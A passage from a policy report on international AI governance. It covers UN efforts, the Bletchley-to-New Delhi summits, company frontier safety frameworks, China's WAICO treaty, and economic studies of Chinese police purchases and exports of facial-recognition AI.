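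Critics reply that this produces only talk. Two and a half years after the first resolution, the UN has a panel that cannot prescribe policy, a Dialogue that has produced no agreement and a Security Council whose strongest member rejects global governance of AI. Common statements have to be vaguer as the membership widens, as human rights advocates found in Geneva. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN "is not in the driver's seat", but added that it had not yet been shut out.

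In 2017, 122 states at a UN conference adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but no state that has them joined. An AI treaty adopted without the leading powers could similarly have many members but cover no frontier laboratories.

Defenders see the UN discussions as groundwork. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence. He said states should use both to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. In the longer run, he wants a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the UN could eventually bring together separate efforts, including deals between small groups of states and between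 the United States and China.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports a modest version of this reply. The two superpowers drafted much of the treaty, and the General Assembly then endorsed it and helped make it nearly universal. Neither step would have been enough alone. The UN could likewise endorse and spread an American-Chinese agreement on AI, and the panel's definitions and evidence might make one easier to write. But the two countries would have to reach the agreement themselves, and countries without frontier laboratories would again be joining a bargain that others made, which many of them came to the UN to avoid.

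Guterres steps down at the end of 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical, because he has pushed for AI governance harder than most governments have. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, so any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate it considers too keen on governing AI.

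## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain began a series of AI summits outside the UN. The host chooses the subject and most of the guests, drafts a declaration and finds out which governments will sign it. A government that refuses cannot stop the others, so a summit can adopt a text that would fail under a consensus rule. None of the declarations is legally binding. Military AI has a separate series of summits.

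| Summit | Host's main aim | Governments behind the text | Missing from the United States, China, Russia and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China and Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, openness and sustainability | 61 countries and regional blocs | The United States, Britain and Russia |
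| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | None |

### What China signed at Bletchley Park

Britain's decision to invite China was contentious. Friends of Europe's *AI regulation* calls the presence of Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, the most unusual feature of a mainly Western event. The United States had long accused Beijing of acquiring data illicitly and of using facial recognition to tighten control over its population. Britain answered that China's heavy investment in AI made its presence more important.

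The summit's subject made the invitation easier to defend. An AI system that nobody can stop threatens a one-party state as much as a democracy, so governments that disagree about surveillance could still discuss it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through a failure to control it. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

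China's signature committed it to very little. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. They accepted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they qualified their promises with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The text sets no limits on models and no deadline apart from the next meeting, and it provides no way to check compliance. It mentions human rights and privacy but not surveillance, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could all sign it without changing how their police use AI.

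A week before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that it would produce no regulatory framework but could be an important first step. China's leaders seem to have valued the summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they now repeatedly praise Bletchley's role, and officials as senior as Premier Li Qiang have called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. Concern about catastrophic risk grew inside China's AI community after the summit, though much better models also appeared in those months and may have been the larger cause.

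### From catastrophe to investment

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. China joined neither. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future, but gives no reason why it stayed out. Dislike of authoritarian governments can't fully explain China's absence, because the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda among the countries that joined.

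The ministers went further than Bletchley in one respect, by promising to develop shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported. These would have given governments a definite standard for judging models, but neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text contains any such thresholds.

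France, which hosted the Paris summit with India as co-organiser, wanted to attract investment in its AI industry and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The declaration called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. Its signatories also warned against "market concentration", The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. China signed this time, and the warning did not work against its interests, since the companies with the largest share of the market are American.

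The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation (DW, 2025). A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation had waned.

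India presented its summit as "AI for All". Many attendees hoped that middle powers could gain a say in a technology that a handful of American and Chinese companies dominate. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and put the investment at $200 billion. The declaration, released a day late on 21 February, has seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. The governments also affirmed respect for national sovereignty, which suits states that don't want others commenting on how they use AI at home.

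The new agenda explains at most part of the growth in participation. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, the United States and Britain signed again, and Russia signed for the first time. But part of the increase reflects the guest list, because Britain had deliberately kept Bletchley small. The change of subject also doesn't explain every refusal. China didn't sign in Seoul, where the main subject was still safety, and the United States didn't sign in Paris, after the focus had moved away from safety.

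The United States more likely signed the New Delhi declaration because doing so committed it to nothing. In the same month, it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no power over any company. An administration that objects even to that panel probably wouldn't have signed a declaration it expected to constrain American laboratories.

### The scientific report and the testing network

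At Bletchley the governments also backed a review of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for Seoul, the first full edition for Paris, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for New Delhi. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) reports that a hundred experts worked on the first full edition and a British ministry provided the staff. Representatives of the UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 countries, including the United States and China, advised them.

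The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks and fake content; malfunctions, including bias and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as job losses and dependence on a single supplier. The list is wider than Bletchley's and gives officials from rival states a shared vocabulary. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which now does similar work, but the summits' report came more than two years earlier.

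Britain set up the first government AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test advanced models and do research on them. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

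In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a new focus on long-term priorities and announced Britain as the network's coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

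The network has continued its technical work under the new name. When its members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just finished their first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which includes how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out everything a model can do. The last of these matters for any future treaty because the same model can look safe in one country and dangerous in another if one laboratory's testers try harder than the other's.

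Canada's institute considered how much evaluators should publish. It favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold details of tests on weapons and cyberattacks, since publishing them could help an attacker or let a developer train its model on the answers. The conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore arises even among friendly governments, and it would be much more severe if China took part.

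### Whether the companies kept their promises

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the list later grew to 20. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and three Chinese firms, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining both. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

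That last promise is stronger than anything governments have accepted at the summits. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that wants to go ahead can set them high or describe them loosely. Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The companies were due to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The evaluation group METR lists six companies without one in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: the three Chinese firms, Inflection AI of the United States, Mistral AI of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. METR treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases. IBM had summarised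 its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. The two counts probably differ because of how they treat these two companies.

All three Chinese signatories failed to keep the promise they made in Seoul, as did five of the other 17. If the eight defaulters had been drawn at random from the 20 signatories, they would have included all three Chinese firms about one time in 20. This hints that Chinese firms were more likely to default, but three companies are a very small sample, and the other five defaulters came from democracies as well as from the Emirates. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that 17 Chinese developers made a similar pledge at home in 2024. Perhaps a promise to their own authorities mattered more to Chinese firms than one made in Seoul.

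Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the whole process. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues allow may be natural in such a young field. They also found, more damagingly, that the frameworks are often worded too vaguely for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

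About 60 percent of the companies completed the publicly visible part, and nobody can say with confidence how many completed the rest. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the watchdog group The Midas Project also concluded that companies had fallen short, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

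### Habits or communiqués

Defenders of the summits can point out that the frameworks have begun to acquire legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements, and a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to adopt one. A legislator who wants to regulate frontier AI now has a dozen documents to work from, probably more than there would have been without the Seoul deadline.

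The shared scientific report may have a less visible influence, because a government is more likely to change its mind about the dangers of a race in response to evidence its own experts helped review than to a rival's warnings. This effect is hard to demonstrate, and the Trump administration argued against new global structures even though it had access to the report.

History partly supports the sceptics. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that lasting rules rarely come from foresight and more often follow a failure. Its examples are the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to agreement on nuclear safety, the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks, and the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017. On this view, the summits are unlikely to produce obligations until something goes badly wrong. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, list two main risks for AI governance,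 "hollowness" and a split in technical standards between regimes led by China and by the G7.

Even in a crisis, governments need people who know how to respond, as the nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. If an AI disaster forces governments to act, agreed tests and officials who already know each other will help. The declarations are harder to defend. Governments called for cooperation at both Bletchley and New Delhi, and although three times as many signed in New Delhi, they said less there about the danger.

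### Geneva and Manchester in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, will run the preparations, and the government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland wants to bring in developing countries and connect rule-making more closely with science. It may also say more about surveillance than earlier hosts did. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, named arbitrary surveillance among the threats when he spoke at the UN's Dialogue for a coalition of about 40 countries that promotes freedom online, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

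Britain has meanwhile turned to the G20, a group of 19 countries plus the EU and the African Union, whose members mainly discuss the world economy. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, told the UN in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he was offering Britain as an "honest broker". The G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

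On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
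4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first is close to Xi's call for human control, and just as open to interpretation. The second resembles what Altman and Bengio asked of the Security Council. The third would turn a declaration into something outsiders could verify, and will probably be the hardest to agree on. The difficulties are also technical. The AI Security Institute, which briefed Burnham, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

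The G20 is attractive as a forum because it includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the General Assembly. But it works by consensus, and its members include Russia, which Britain left out of the Bletchley summit but cannot exclude from the G20 summit in Manchester. Taiwan is not a member, despite its chip factories.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says in its subtitle that Britain "needs the US and China on board". The US holds the G20 presidency until the end of 2026, and a White House official said in September that it would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain might avoid this objection by having existing institutes do the checks, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's institute. Either Chinese companies would then have to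 let testers from a network that China does not belong to examine their models, or Beijing would have to supply experts whom Washington trusted.

Burnham said that waiting for the November summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain has put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A government that stalls the compact could therefore also delay British legislation.

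## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a permanent organisation with its own treaty and headquarters, unlike the AI summits, which move from one host to the next. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more countries signed within about two weeks. The United States, the European Union, Japan and India have stayed out.

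### From an initiative to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It stated principles but created no institution. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces WAICO to two of those principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the idea that AI should become a global public good, developed under the UN to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

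China then built support at the UN, where it and Zambia chair a group on AI skills that includes about 80 countries and UN bodies (Basu, *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, 2026). Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN (Pandaily, *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*).

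The signing came just under a year after the proposal. China probably moved so fast because it did most of the work itself. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the agreement article by article, describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out.

### What the signatories agreed

WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a "non-discriminatory environment", to widen access to AI, and to address its risks together. It covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need technology with members that can supply it, coordinating technical standards and rules, and encouraging open-source AI.

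| Subject | What the agreement provides | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Organs | A Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat | Who will lead them, and what powers the Council's chair will have |
| Voting | Consensus; if that fails, two-thirds of members present and voting | Detailed rules of procedure |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members | – |
| Funding | Annual contributions, approved donations and income from projects | How much each member pays |
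| Joining | Open to every state, with the Council's approval | Which non-members will become observers |
| Leaving | At least a year's written notice | – |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | The date |

No government appears to have announced ratification by early December 2026, so the "founding members" do not yet have a working organisation.

The voting rule prevents any one state from blocking a decision, unlike the consensus rule in the talks on biological weapons. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would make a quorum, and 17 of those 25 could pass a decision. China would have one vote and no veto. If only three states ratified, two would make a quorum, and both would have to agree. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

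China will have other kinds of influence, since it hosts the organisation and supplies most of what the members want from it. The funding rules may add to this influence. Members will pay according to a scale that sorts countries into classes, borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. WAICO can also take money from companies if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims. Chinese AI firms could therefore help fund a body that coordinates standards for their own products.

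The only concrete duty Magliveras describes is paying the annual contribution. He mentions no limits on models, required safety tests or inspections, so there is very little compliance to check. He suggests that the Council might later adopt binding principles without a new treaty. A two-thirds majority might then be able to bind members that voted against them, although those members could still leave.

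### Who has signed

One way to classify the members is by their ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. The ratings below are from *Freedom in the World 2025*, which covers events in 2024. An asterisk marks the eight countries that signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

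| Rating | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Free (4) | Brazil, Dominica\*, Senegal, South Africa |
| Partly free (10) | Georgia\*, Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Pakistan, Serbia, Togo\*, Zambia |
| Not free (23) | Algeria, Belarus, Brunei\*, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Iran\*, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Russia, Sudan\*, Tajikistan, Tanzania\*, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam\* |

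Freedom House rates about 62 percent of the signatories as not free, roughly twice the share among all the countries it rates. But the group also includes Brazil and South Africa, where governments lose elections and courts rule against them, and Indonesia, which has some 280 million people and competitive elections. The eight later signatures left the balance almost unchanged.

A Chinese science body estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people, according to SESEC. By recent population figures, they have only about 40 percent of the world's people, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that share.

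Countries that sign can still join Western agreements. Georgia signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, in September 2024, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Georgia and Serbia are both candidates to join the European Union.

### Models, training and the fear of denial

At the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to Caixin Global. He also promised AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. The training offer is small. Even if only the other 36 signatories shared the places, each would get about 28 a year, and the offer is open to developing countries in general.

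Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office and said that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors.

Models are the easiest of these for China to provide. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-source model Kimi K3. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) noted that it ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two models from Anthropic. The model is free, but users still have to pay for the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Many of the signatories would have to rent or buy such chips abroad. China has few to spare,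 and American export controls keep it from buying the best ones.

Countries can also lose access to foreign AI models. Pakistan, a founding member, has warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology. This worry is reasonable because a rule that keeps a powerful model from terrorists may also keep it from a hospital in Karachi. Veronika Blablová mentions in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that Washington briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. She thinks such sudden changes make China look like the steadier partner.

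The opposing worry is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users anywhere can remove its safeguards. WAICO promises technology but, according to Magliveras, does not require inspections in return, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. This makes WAICO easy to join but gives up one of the few incentives that could persuade a government to accept safety checks.

WAICO could still help improve AI safety. Blablová cites studies that found the safeguards on some leading Chinese models easier to bypass with prompts than those on comparable Western models, so better testing would help every country that uses them. According to Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xi's speech in Shanghai was the first time he is known to have specifically mentioned loss of control over AI. She was not sure that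 Chinese leaders fear the same failures as safety researchers abroad. WAICO's three work priorities are building skills, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN; they do not include safety testing.

### Public good, rulebook or market

Beijing presents its open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The claim has some merit, since people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, and a government with a copy can adapt it to a local language without asking permission.

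However, the agreement only encourages open-source AI. On Magliveras's account, it doesn't oblige any member to keep its models open, and China may not keep its own open. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. If Beijing restricts downloads, Pakistan's complaint will apply to China as well. Chinese developers also have a financial reason to close their models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, notes that a company can't charge much for a model that anyone may copy, so Chinese developers may struggle to fund the next one.

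Others see WAICO chiefly as a rival to Western-led rules. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a deliberate counterweight to bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Basu expects China to settle common positions among the members and then take them to the UN. The 37 signatories make up 19 percent of the General Assembly, too few to pass a proposal alone but enough to give it substantial early support.

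Technical standards may matter more than votes. If members bought AI systems according to a standard that Chinese products already met, American and European companies would have to redesign theirs or lose the sales. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, puts harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. But WAICO has no standards or rules of its own so far, and Thome wrote in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) that little was known about how it would fit into China's wider plans.

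The evidence is strongest for the view that WAICO will help to sell Chinese technology. Its written functions include matching supply with demand, it may earn income from projects, and China is by far the largest supplier among the members. Chinese conduct also fits this view. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes officials and executives pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia on the sidelines of a UN conference. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, warns of a "tech trap" in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*.

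A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model can replace it fairly cheaply, but one that has bought Chinese data centres and networks, and trained its staff on them, would find it much harder to switch. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through such infrastructure than through documents. If that happens, much of the rule-making will happen through WAICO's commercial activities.

### Sovereignty and human rights

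WAICO's principles include "respecting the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations", according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. China argues that countries differ in their history and needs, so each should choose its own AI technology and rules for it. This argument appeals to democracies too, especially those tired of adapting to rules from Washington or Brussels.

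The same principle makes it harder to criticise how a government treats its own people. If another state objects to police using facial recognition to track protesters, the government can reply that its use of AI at home is nobody else's business. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, says in CEIAS's collection that China's idea of sovereignty leaves digital governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law".

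WAICO's purposes and functions, as Magliveras sets them out, refer to ethical and human-centred AI but not to human rights. WAICO follows the UN Charter, and one of the Charter's aims is to promote human rights. But the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, and a government under criticism will naturally cite that provision.

Caster expects WAICO's influence to come from training officials and building networks until Chinese practice looks normal. This is plausible, though hard to measure. Members with freer politics could resist that influence. Fourteen of the 37 signatories are free or partly free, and 13 countries could block a decision if all 37 voted. But at least 13 of these 14 would have to vote together, and nothing suggests that Pakistan, Serbia and Brazil want the same things from AI.

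Beijing's respect for other people's choices also has limits. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that Taiwan is developing its own language model, partly to avoid depending on Chinese ones, and finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Basu adds that a Chinese model might censor subjects such as the right to protest, even for users abroad. Engineers can retrain an open model to remove such censorship, but many governments joined WAICO because they lack engineers.

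### How outsiders have responded

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, but Basu finds that the plan contains no diplomatic agenda of its own. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. The United States is therefore competing with China for customers while leaving some of the forums where governments discuss rules. Early in 2026 it withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet.

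The European Union already has its AI Act, and Magliveras expects it never to join the organization. Caster still wants the EU to pay attention, and calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call".

India is the most conspicuous large developing country not to have joined. It belongs to the BRICS group with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, which all signed. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, gives Pakistan's membership as one reason, since Pakistan relies heavily on Chinese weapons. India also wants to speak for poorer countries on AI, as its own summit showed, and joining an organization based in Shanghai would do little to help it do so.

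António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was much warmer. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global reported that he praised China's open-source models and asked for commonly recognised standards, based on international law, for testing models, identifying risks and deciding who is liable for harm. Once it is set up, WAICO's Council could take up that request.

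## AI surveillance and the governments that gain from it

China maintains that each country may govern AI at home as it sees fit. Critics suspect that it wants to protect AI surveillance, the use of AI to identify, track or profile people, which may help rulers stay in power and which international rules might take away from them. This motive can explain how a government negotiates only if surveillance is useful enough to defend and the proposed rules threaten it. The best evidence on how useful it is comes from contracts for China's police, because the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts.

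### What the police buy after a protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. It found about 28,000 contracts with the police and other security agencies. It measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports.

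The researchers compared each prefecture, an area usually centred on one city, with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

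A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the economists used the weather to test whether unrest itself led to purchases. Weather affects whether people gather but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, because a storm changes little when nobody was going to protest. When the economists used only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24, so the lower figures are probably safer to rely on.

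Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so the method relies on protests elsewhere. Those protests might worry a police chief even if his own city stays calm.

### Whether the purchases reduce protest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of places with and without it would mislead. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. With everything in standard deviations from the average, their estimate is

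effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police AI).

The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no significant difference to protest either. This counts against the idea that protest was lower simply because some places were richer or better run. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and gave more of their new recruits desk jobs.

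The evidence that AI reduces protest is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Although weather is close to random, the amount of AI a police force has is not, and a force that buys AI may also discourage protest in other ways. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Protests that depend on the weather may also be the least determined. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

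### What the suppliers gain

Police contracts seem to help the AI industry as well. After winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers, and the company's chance of starting to export tripled. One likely reason is that contractors can train their software on police data, such as street video.

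Companies that win police contracts might already be better, so Beraja and colleagues compared them with companies that won other government contracts in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still had almost ten more products. Adjusting for company and contract size reduced the gap to four, which was no longer statistically significant. The economists think this adjustment corrects too much, since a large contract is part of the benefit. They also have to infer a political motive from the timing, because no contract states one.

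If these findings are right, a treaty that stopped police from buying facial recognition would somewhat reduce both commercial innovation and government control in China. But the data cover facial-recognition companies up to 2020, so they are a poor guide to how much today's frontier laboratories have benefited from police contracts.

### Who sells to whom

The same economists then studied the international trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They started with a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report and searched company websites and news for more sales. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. The economists sorted buyers by Polity score, which rates political institutions from −10 to 10, and counted those scoring 7 or more as mature democracies.

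Among the 100 largest economies, the average country bought this many times:

| Seller | Mature democracies (48) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies were the bigger customers, probably because they are richer. The economists therefore adjusted for income and distance, and compared AI with other advanced exports, such as robots. After these adjustments, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than expected from its other advanced exports. The American figure was close to zero, so the United States favoured neither group. Both estimates have wide margins of error. By a rough calculation, a gap this large between the two countries would appear about one time in 15 even if they did not differ.

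Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China when they had more unrest, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase. There was no similar pattern in their purchases from American suppliers or in mature democracies' purchases from Chinese suppliers.

Election quality fell further in less democratic countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. The estimate for American AI was about as large but less certain. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government tightening control may buy surveillance and weaken elections at the same time, so they don't treat the purchases as the cause. Only 1 of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers, but chance could easily produce a difference that size in such small groups.

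The study relies on public announcements, and American companies may not announce sales to unpopular governments. China still stood out from other exporters when the economists excluded the United States, but that doesn't correct the American figures. They knew the price of only about 5 percent of deals, and a deal could be anything from security for a bridge to a city-wide police network. Their data also can't show whether China's pattern comes from subsidies, low prices or software that suits police states.

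### Large models in police stations and courts

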